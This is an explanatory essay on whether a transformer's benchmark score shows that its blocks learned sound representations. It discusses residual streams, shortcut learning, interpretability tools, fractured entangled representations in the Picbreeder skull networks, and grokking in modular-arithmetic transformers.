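# Does a transformer's good benchmark score show that each of its blocks has learned sound representations?

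## Transformer blocks, benchmark scores and what a sound representation would be

A transformer is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a prediction by passing it through a stack of nearly identical units called blocks, or layers in many papers. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for translation, and it now underlies almost every large language model and many image classifiers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 blocks. People rank these models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or pictures with known answers. A benchmark score is a single figure, usually the share of answers the model gets right, and it is calculated only from the model's final output. But each block produces its own description of the input, a pattern of activations called a representation, and people often take a good score as evidence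 that these representations are good too.

### Inside a block

A language model cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An image model cuts a picture into small square patches and treats them in the same way. The model maps each token or patch to a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model, and every block then changes that vector a little. This changing vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last block, a step called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, or for every category in an image classifier, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

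Each block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take in material from the vector for a noun several words earlier. In language models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward part, which most papers call an MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the stream and overwrite nothing. Writing h(l) for the stream on entry to block l:

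h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe a transformer block in two steps. The attention part takes a rescaled copy of the block's input, h(l). The feed-forward part then takes a rescaled copy of h(l) + attention(l), where attention(l) is the output of the attention part. The block's total contribution is h(l+1) − h(l).

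This view of the network comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the stream is the original vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added, and blocks pass information to one another through it. What one block adds stays in the stream until another block subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information this way, by adding its negative, perhaps to free up room. So a block can make a large contribution to the stream that is absent from the output.

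Training begins with random weights. For each example, the training program compares the final output with the right answer, works out how a small change in each weight of every block would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. No block has a target of its own, so any intermediate representations will do if the final error is low. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that standard networks don't require these representations to make sense to a human.

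### The inference, and its best defence

The inference being tested is that because a transformer scores well on benchmarks and computes its answers from the representations in its blocks, each block has learned good representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) use "representational optimism" for the broader hope that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow. They argue against it, citing networks that have the same output but very different internals. They add that people rarely state this view outright, which makes it hard to attribute to anyone in particular. However, there is real evidence for representational optimism.

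Csordás and colleagues plotted the scores of 132 base language models (models without later training to follow instructions) from a public leaderboard, and the deeper ones generally did better. Depth remained a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001) in a regression that also included the widths of the residual stream and the feed-forward part. It is hard to see why adding blocks would help if they learned nothing useful. But the regression compares whole models, so it cannot show which blocks provide the benefit, and Csordás and colleagues also doubt that models use their depth well.

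Transfer to new tasks is a stronger argument that a good benchmark score reflects sound representations. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional networks, the type that dominated image recognition before transformers. Their accuracies on the ImageNet benchmark ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on the activations just below its output, using 12 other datasets that covered subjects such as food, aircraft and textures. ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the new tasks at r = 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on each new task, the correlation was 0.96.

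The same paper shows that the first correlation, r = 0.99 for frozen features, depends on how the networks were trained. It held when all the networks shared the same training settings. Among publicly released versions, which did not, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues attributed the difference to four training choices, such as randomly switching off units or softening the target labels. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but they changed transfer performance by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet score can therefore have features that differ greatly in how well they transfer. The features also all came from one place near the output, so even the 0.99 correlation is not a test of the lower layers.

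Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a reason, which the correlations do not, why success should constrain a model's internal representations. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks also represented images more similarly, placing the same images close to one another. They explain this by arguing that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so broader training pushes models towards a common solution. They conjecture that this solution is a statistical model of reality itself. Even if they are right that models converge, the shared representations may not be sound, because models that learn from similar pictures may well learn the same errors. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the related objection that similarity between two systems does not establish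 what the states of either one represent.

### Four tests of soundness

In ordinary engineering usage, as Landau and Keren describe it, any internal encoding of the data counts as a representation if the model can compute something with it. By that standard almost every block has one, and a "good" representation is just a useful one. Philosophers set a stricter standard. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that a system's state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour concerning the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. These conditions determine whether a state represents something at all, but they can be adapted to judge how well it does so. Together with Kumar and colleagues' requirement that representations be well organised,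 they yield four tests: a sound representation is decodable, used, robust and well organised.

A representation is decodable if one can recover the relevant information from it. In a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, the representation after the sixth block is decodable if a simple classifier can tell sick lungs from healthy ones using only the activations there. Yetman makes the idea exact with mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise at the value of X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once one knows Y. If X and Y are independent, the difference is zero. Decodability is a weak requirement, since the Toronto map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock. Similarly, a state that responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light, carries information about both. Landau and Keren apply this old puzzle,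 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to neural networks.

Information can be decodable from a block's output even if the network's answer doesn't depend on it. For example, if erasing the pneumonia information after the sixth block of the X-ray network left every diagnosis unchanged, that information would be decodable but the network wouldn't be using it to make diagnoses.

A robust representation relies on features that hold outside the training data. Relying on features that don't has been known as shortcut learning since 2020, when Geirhos and colleagues grouped many scattered failures under that name. They define a shortcut by narrowing down the decision rules a network could adopt. Some of these rules fit the training data. Some of those also work on new data from the same source, so they score well on a standard benchmark. Only a portion of these high-scoring rules still work when the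 source changes, and the rest are shortcuts.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but once the shapes could appear elsewhere it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. Going by position, going by shape and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have given the same score on the original test, and there may be other such rules. They also describe a real pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The hospital's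 identity is decodable and the detector's answer depends on it, but it has little to do with lungs.

Organisation is the subtlest of the four. In a well-organised network, each concept has one mechanism, which can change without disturbing unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if, for example, the network adds numbers by one mechanism in calculus problems and by another in physics problems, so improving one does not improve the other. It is entangled if, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a generated image also change the foliage behind them. They compare such a representation to spaghetti code, which is full of special cases and pasted duplicates but may run perfectly well. They concede that real networks may never reach the ideal, in which every capability is unified and separate from the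 rest.

A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of whether a transformer's blocks have learned sound representations. A bad score does not prove that the representations are bad, because a model can use a sound representation wrongly. Yetman gives the example of a driver who has a correct map but always gets lost because he consistently holds it the wrong way round.

### Three models with the same score

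A model's blocks can do many different things and still produce the same score, as a made-up example shows. In this example, the residual stream is a single number, the model has two blocks, and the task is to turn an input of 3 into an output of 6.

| Model | First block adds | Second block adds | Stream after first block | Output | Output without first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
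| B | 10 | −7 | 13 | 6 | −4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

All three models score perfectly. In A the blocks share the work. In B the first block overshoots wildly and the second repairs the damage, and in C the first block does nothing. The score demands only that the two additions come to 3, which infinitely many pairs of numbers do. The same holds for a real transformer with L blocks. Adding up the block equation from bottom to top gives

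h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and feed-forward updates,

and the blocks affect the training error only through h(L).

The example leaves out a dependence between blocks that matters a great deal in practice. In a real transformer, each block computes its update from the stream it receives, so its update depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the second block of model A added half of the value it received. With both blocks, the stream would still go from 3 to 4 to 6, but deleting the first block would now leave 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 instead of 5. The drop in the output therefore includes both the missing block's own update and the resulting change in the later block's update.

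The toy model exaggerates the freedom blocks have, as an optimist in the manner of Huh and colleagues could fairly point out. One input and one target make a single equation, whereas a benchmark has thousands of inputs and a block must apply the same weights to all of them, so far fewer combinations work. But each additional test item adds a constraint only on the output, not on the steps in between. Model C can fit any number of test items if its second block has the capacity to do the whole job alone. Finding out how often trained networks resemble A, B or C requires examining their internals.

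### Tools for looking inside

Lincroft and colleagues divide the methods into observational ones, which examine the internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change it and measure the effect on the output. Only interventional methods give direct evidence of whether the network uses something in that state.

The probe is the oldest observational method in wide use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places its heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued much of what the activations of language networks contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run labelled examples through a trained network, record the activations at a chosen block, and train a small classifier to predict the label, such as each word's part of speech, from those activations alone. An accuracy of, say, 87.8% is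 hard to interpret without a baseline, because probes often do fairly well even on the activations of a network with random weights. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore trained the same probe on scrambled labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. They called the difference selectivity. Simple linear probes tend to have high selectivity, and more flexible ones low selectivity. Still, even the most selective probe shows only that information can be decoded from the activations. Belinkov, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy built training sets in which a property never varied, and so could not help the network with its task, yet a probe could still recover the property.

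The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to the stream after an intermediate block, as though that block were the last, and lists the top-ranked tokens. It needs no additional training. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the state at the word "Tower" after block 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Comparing these lists across blocks shows where in the stack the eventual answer becomes visible. However, later blocks may overwrite a leading token, and they may also rely on information that never appears as a likely word. The early blocks are the hardest to interpret, and later variants of the lens try to compensate for the mismatch between early and final states. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two of these variants. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each block, and the Jacobian lens estimates how changes at a given block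 affect the final state on average.

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring the difference. To skip block s, Csordás and colleagues set h(s+1) equal to h(s) and let the remaining blocks run as usual. Alternatively, they replace the stream at one position with its average over many examples, which removes whatever was specific to the input. Removing blocks permanently, usually to make a model cheaper to run, is called pruning. Ablation can show that a particular measure depends on a block, so a claim that a block is redundant should name the measure, such as exam accuracy or the probability of the next word. It cannot show what the block does. In model B, deleting the first block ruins performance, although most of what that block adds is an error that the second block cancels. A small effect is also ambiguous, because later blocks may make up for the loss.

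Activation patching is more specific, since it swaps in a particular piece of information instead of removing everything. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the first and stores its activations. The researcher runs the second, which yields "Rome", then runs it again with the activation at one block and position replaced by the stored one. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the inputs. If nothing changes, the difference was encoded elsewhere. Lincroft and colleagues patched the state after block 20 at "Tower" into a sentence about the Colosseum and got "Paris", even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first for the same state. A single patch covers one pair of sentences and one place in the network, so researchers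 usually test many of each.

Similarity measures compare whole representations. The simplest is the cosine between two vectors, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Researchers often use it to compare the stream before and after a block. This cosine can be close to 1 even when the block adds something entirely new, because the stream is usually much longer than any one update. For example, if the stream has length 100 and a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine is still 0.995. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring states had very high cosines, often close to 1. They learned more by comparing the update itself with the stream. A cosine near zero suggests that the block is adding a new feature, a positive one suggests that it is strengthening an existing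 feature, and a negative one suggests that it is erasing a feature.

Cosine similarity cannot compare vectors of different widths, or vectors from two models whose coordinates are unrelated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can compare both. It tabulates how similar every pair of inputs is in each representation, then measures how closely the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its common linear form, CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y hold one row of activations per input, with each column shifted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

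A high CKA shows that two representations arrange the inputs alike, but not why. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proved that unrelated representations get a positive score by chance, and that this chance score grows with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. Picking the best match among many pairs of blocks inflates it further. When the three researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, global measures such as CKA no longer showed most of the convergence between image and language models. Agreement about which inputs are near neighbours survived. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on that kind of measure, so their finding holds in a narrower form. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) casts more doubt on similarity as a sign of learning, because it found that language models with random weights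 had a CKA of 0.864 with one another and trained ones only 0.612.

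## Two networks that draw the same skull in different ways

A large model has too many neurons to inspect individually, so measures such as CKA reduce a whole representation to one number. Kumar and colleagues instead studied networks small enough for a person to look at every neuron. Two of these networks draw the same skull. People evolved one by choosing images they liked, while the other was trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that is also used to train transformers. Their internals look so different that the pair is now the main evidence for the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, training a network to meet a fixed objective tends to leave its internals badly organised, even when its output is right.

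### Networks that draw pictures

Each network is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which computes the colour of one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y, distance from the centre and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position draws the whole picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour because the network takes no other inputs. Colouring each position by how strongly a neuron inside the network responds there gives an equally complete record of that neuron. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

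The neurons in a CPPN apply various functions, including sines and the bell-shaped Gaussian, 2e^(−z²) − 1. A Gaussian neuron that receives only x has the same value at x and −x, so its picture is symmetric about the vertical axis. Later neurons that take its output as input can be symmetric too, without computing the symmetry again.

The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. Nobody set a target, and people chose by looking at the pictures, not the networks that drew them.

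NEAT produces irregular wiring, with some connections that skip several layers. Kumar and colleagues kept the skull network's wiring, randomised its weights and tried three times to make it draw the skull again using gradient descent, but every attempt got stuck. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary one, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. These are plain layers of neurons, not transformer blocks. They sorted the neurons by the order in which the network computes them and put those it can compute in parallel into the same layer. Where a connection skipped layers, such as one from layer 2 to layer 7, they added neurons in the layers between to pass the value along unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same calculation as the original.

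For the comparison, the researchers gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels of the skull. The copy looks identical to the original. Because the two networks share an architecture, the trained copy could in principle have ended up with the evolved network's weights, so the architecture can't explain why it didn't.

### Neuron pictures and weight sweeps

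In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull and to its eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures, and the rest are copies passed on to later layers. The network trained to draw the same skull has many more distinct pictures, most of them fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull. Left-right symmetry appears only in its output, after 12 layers without it.

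The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures from the site. The evolved butterfly network is symmetric from early on, while its trained copy encodes the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network handles the background, the body of the apple and the stem in separate neurons and combines them later. In its trained copy, nearly every neuron responds to some mixture of the three.

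Neuron pictures are only observational, so Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight, held the others fixed and redrew the picture at each value. One weight in the evolved skull network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Sweeps of the trained skull network produced meaningless distortions, which almost always broke the symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem, and another changed the colour of both the background and the stem. The researchers chose the printed sweeps to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also published the full set.

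These pictures illustrate the terms in the hypothesis. Symmetry in the evolved skull is unified because the same weights shape both sides, while in the trained butterfly it is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two wings. The stem of the evolved apple is factored, meaning that it can move while everything else stays still, whereas the stem of the trained apple is entangled with the body and the background.

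Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained networks were well organised in a way that single neurons hide. The activations in a layer are points in a space, and each neuron is only one of many possible axes for describing them. Using the axes along which the activations varied most (principal component analysis) gave pictures that were only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that favours no particular axes, and again only the evolved network gave coherent variations on its picture. The unusual neuron functions didn't explain the disorder either, because standard networks, whose neurons set negative values to zero, were also disorganised.

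### The case against representational optimism

If two networks agree on every possible input but differ this much inside, no test of their outputs can reveal which is better organised. This first step of Kumar and colleagues' argument is secure. The skull example also answers part of the optimist's reply that many test items leave little freedom inside a model, because the two networks agreed on all 65,536 pixels, the complete domain, and still reached very different solutions.

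They then argue that the difference matters for learning, creativity and generalisation. Learning moves a network to a nearby setting of its weights. The settings near the evolved skull network include ones that draw other plausible skulls, while most of those near the trained copy draw broken ones. A new face should therefore be harder for the trained copy to learn. They extrapolate that large models with good scores may have internals like the trained copy's.

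The claim that tidy internals improve learning is much weaker than the logical point. The researchers inferred the advantage from the weight sweeps, rather than training both networks to draw a second skull and comparing how quickly they learned. The sweeps are also a test biased towards the evolved networks. NEAT made each generation by altering weights, and people continued the lines whose altered versions they liked. A sweep makes the same kind of alteration, so the evolved skull network descends from many networks that did well on something close to this test, whereas gradient descent only reduced the error in a single fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that people's preference for pictures that could lead to more interesting ones helped organise the networks.

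The standard of comparison is also a problem, because a single still picture shows the skull's symmetry but contains no information about winking. A network could reproduce the picture in the shortest possible way without having a separate control for an eye. Kumar and colleagues accept this, which is why they distinguish good organisation from mere compression. They find it surprising that Picbreeder's networks acquired such controls without a large set of example skulls with moving parts. The finding shows that this is possible, but it also makes the trained copy's lack of a winking weight less of a failure.

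*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the skull paper, reports that a small transformer learned arithmetic in far fewer steps when its training also rewarded regular activations. This supports the claim that organisation can help learning, but it comes from a different kind of network and task and does not show whether the evolved skull network would learn faster than its copy.

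### Human selection, single images and architecture

The three evolved examples are among Picbreeder's notable successes, while most possible CPPNs draw uninterpretable blobs, so people's taste might account for the tidy internals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a partial test of this, a reconstruction of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, choose the pictures. The researchers kept CPPNs and NEAT, and gave the agents different personalities through their instructions. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes a skull that these agents evolved, which changed smoothly under perturbation and was less fractured than one made directly by gradient descent. So the effect doesn't require a person to choose the pictures. But this is only one skull, and vision-language models learn from material that people made,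 so their choices may reflect human taste too.

Another objection is that each network draws only one image, while a useful model must handle millions of different cases. Kumar and colleagues reply that the image is not comparable to one answer from a chatbot. Each pixel position is an input and each colour an answer, so the whole picture corresponds to everything the model can do. This is correct, but it doesn't address variety. A network that had to draw a trillion skulls might represent their symmetry only once because that is more efficient, much as Huh and colleagues' argument about shared solutions would predict. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible, but they also consider it possible that more skulls would just increase fracture while lowering the error. They leave the experiment to future work.

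It is also unclear how much of the disorder comes from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues stress the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors first became symmetric, then developed a face with eyes and a mouth, and only later resembled a skull. Gradient descent, by contrast, was applied to the finished image from the start. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without human guidance. The resulting networks were considerably more bloated than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

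Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that architecture also matters. They kept the weights that encode the special wiring of a converted Picbreeder network, randomised the others and trained the network by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the result was partly organised, and many of its neuron pictures were symmetric. They also pruned fully connected networks by repeatedly removing neurons whose pictures closely resembled another's in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric pictures. Other pruning methods that reached the same size did not leave such pictures, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

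To put a number on organisation, Do and colleagues nudged each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is

compositional score = (weights whose change leaves the object recognisable) / (all non-zero weights).

Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while the new method always scored above 0. When the researchers made the networks up to three layers shallower or deeper, each picture's score peaked at a particular depth and fell on either side of it. More complex pictures tended to need more layers, though the relationship was noisy. At least in these small networks, extra depth can make organisation worse, so the higher benchmark scores that deeper language models usually get may not mean that they are better organised.

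A weight that does nothing still gets a good score, since changing it leaves the skull recognisable. The score therefore measures tolerance to damage more directly than whether each weight controls something meaningful. Sheppard and colleagues briefly mention another follow-up, by Xu (2026), which applies total variation to the activations of such networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for a speckled neuron picture than for a smooth one. It could replace judging by eye how irregular a picture is. However, a blank picture has a total variation of zero, and a neuron with a smooth picture may still mix two unrelated concepts.

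None of these networks is a transformer. They have no attention and, in the trained skull's case, no residual stream. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that transformers share weights differently and may be more or less prone to fracture. Do and colleagues avoided transformers because nobody knows what a well-organised solution would look like in one. This is the most serious limit on the argument, because the skull comparison works only when the evolved network provides a good solution to measure the other against, and no such reference exists for a large language model.

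A large model could be fractured and still have learned something real. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a philosophical account that allows for both. On this account, a system understands a property of a thing if its internal model captures real regularities, is stably connected to the thing and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and pure memorisation involves none.

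Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often understand, but through many locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable principles. To illustrate this, Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable parameters to reproduce a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network approximated it by joining many flat pieces, although the landscape's formula contains none. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull network an imposter that never understood the symmetry of what it drew. On Freeborn's view, such a network could still have some understanding of the skull if its weights capture regularities in the picture and don't merely store it. On both views, correct predictions don't show how organised a network is internally.

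### Evidence from large models

Most of Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is behavioural. They asked GPT-3 how many things someone has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that GPT-3 had different mechanisms for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which might mean that one mechanism had replaced several, or only that the separate ones had improved.

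Even in the revision of October 2026, the newest model they test is GPT-4o, in versions from March and April 2025. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three trials to do the same with the words in a sentence. Its image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's hand with one.

These examples are suggestive at best, because each prompt had only three trials and the paired tasks differ in more than the concept in question. Replacing "I" with "you" in a sentence makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, which pushes the model to change a word it should leave alone. Numbers create no such conflict. Kumar and colleagues read the error as a sign that grammar is entangled with following instructions. They may be right, but a model with a perfectly unified way of counting positions could make the same error if it gave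 too much weight to grammar. Similarly, GPT-3 may have added correctly but misread the list of birds.

Evidence from inside a model is better because it concerns the mechanism itself. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on legal move sequences in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded the state of the board, which seemed to show that it had learned how the game works. A later analysis found that it computed the board's state with many narrow rules. One applied only when someone had just played on square A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. The board can be decoded from the model's activations, but its rules are fractured, since a person would use one principle for every row. However, the model is small and was trained only on Othello.

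More recent findings about large models are mixed, as Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge. Several groups have found that language models arrange numbers, colours and the days of the week along simple, regular curves in their activations, which looks like good organisation. But GPT-5's performance at following instructions dropped by 18.3% when researchers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in fragments. They also say that fracture is becoming harder to detect because developers train new models on tasks that exposed it in old ones, and they call for better measures.

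### Proofs at the borders of knowledge

If fracture is worst where data are scarce, it should be most visible in new areas of science and mathematics. Kumar and colleagues explicitly predict this. They expect language models to fail to extend the relevant principles at the borders of human knowledge, and so to be clumsy with unfamiliar material.

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes several of them in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). He reports that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, until then a famous open problem, implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Aaronson cites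 Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI's system was therefore able to produce something new at the edge of a field, whatever its internals look like. Aaronson reports that it also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

A proof is still only an output. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, but not how the model found those steps, how many attempts failed first, or whether the model could use the same idea in a neighbouring problem. Clumsy search is also less of a handicap in mathematics than in most fields, because checking an argument is much easier than inventing it, so a system can propose many bad arguments and discard them. A biologist may have to wait months for an experiment to test a new hypothesis.

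Kumar and colleagues' own reasoning implies that the proofs can't show that a model's internals are unified, any more than the perfect skull could. But if they count every odd mistake as a sign of fracture, and every success as compatible with it, no behaviour could count against their hypothesis. The proofs do weaken the claim that fracture, if present, keeps models from original work. Researchers would have to intervene inside the model to find out whether it is fractured. They could, for example, disable the components that carry out a technique in one proof and see whether the model loses the same technique in another. If it does, the two proofs probably share a mechanism; otherwise, the model probably has more than one way of carrying out the technique.

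## Small transformers that learn modular arithmetic

Researchers can study small transformers that learn modular arithmetic almost as completely as they can study the networks that draw skulls. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that researchers can test a network on every problem it did not see in training, because the number of problems is finite. They also know good algorithms for the task, which they can compare with the network's internals.

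### Delayed generalisation

Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number z, from 0 to 96, for which y × z leaves a remainder of x when divided by 97. With a modulus of 5, for example, 2 divided by 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Modulo 97, there are 97 possible values of x and 96 of y (y can't be zero), which makes 9,312 problems. Sheppard and colleagues trained a transformer with two blocks on half of these problems and tested it on the other half. It got 99% of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

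Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported this kind of delayed generalisation and gave it its name. They also found that the less training data a network had, the longer it took to generalise.

For most of the run, then, the network scored nearly perfectly on the half of the table it was trained on and about zero on the other half. The training score is weak evidence about the representations, since a network can reach it by memorising 4,656 answers, which doesn't help with the other half.

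The usual explanation for the eventual change involves weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising answers requires larger weights than using a general method, so weight decay gradually favours the general method even when both give correct answers on the training problems.

### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer on 30% of the additions modulo 113. They then used its weights and activations to reconstruct the algorithm it had learned by the end of training.

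The algorithm turns numbers into angles. Modulo 5, each step is a fifth of a circle, or 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. They add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so adding the angles gives 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5 without a separate step to subtract 5.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. For two numbers a and b, a modulus P and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Attention and the feed-forward part then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

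cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. In the example, the score is 1 for the right answer, 2, then 0.31 for 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The trained network gets a much wider margin by doing the calculation at five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. A larger k puts neighbouring numbers further apart on the circle, up to 166 degrees for k = 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

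Sines and cosines could be decodable from the activations even if the network did not use them, so Nanda and colleagues tested for use by changing parts of the network and measuring the loss, the error that training reduces. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part, 433 closely followed a simple trigonometric formula at a single frequency (one value of k). Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the feed-forward part affects the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

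That is unusually strong evidence. The representation passes the first two tests of soundness. Within this task it also passes the third, because the algorithm works for all 12,769 pairs. It is less obvious whether the representation is well organised. Five versions of the same calculation could count as five mechanisms for one concept, which would be a kind of fracture. But the model runs all five on every problem and adds their scores, whereas GPT-3 appears to count pencils one way and ducks another.

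### What happens while the score is flat

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The first is how well the network does when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output scores. The second is how well it does on its training problems when those frequencies are removed. As long as the network answers from memory, removing them should do little harm.

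For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training problems and did not use the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing those frequencies harmed performance more and more, and the output from those frequencies alone began to improve. Meanwhile, the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training and the held-out problems. Performance on held-out problems suddenly improved only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

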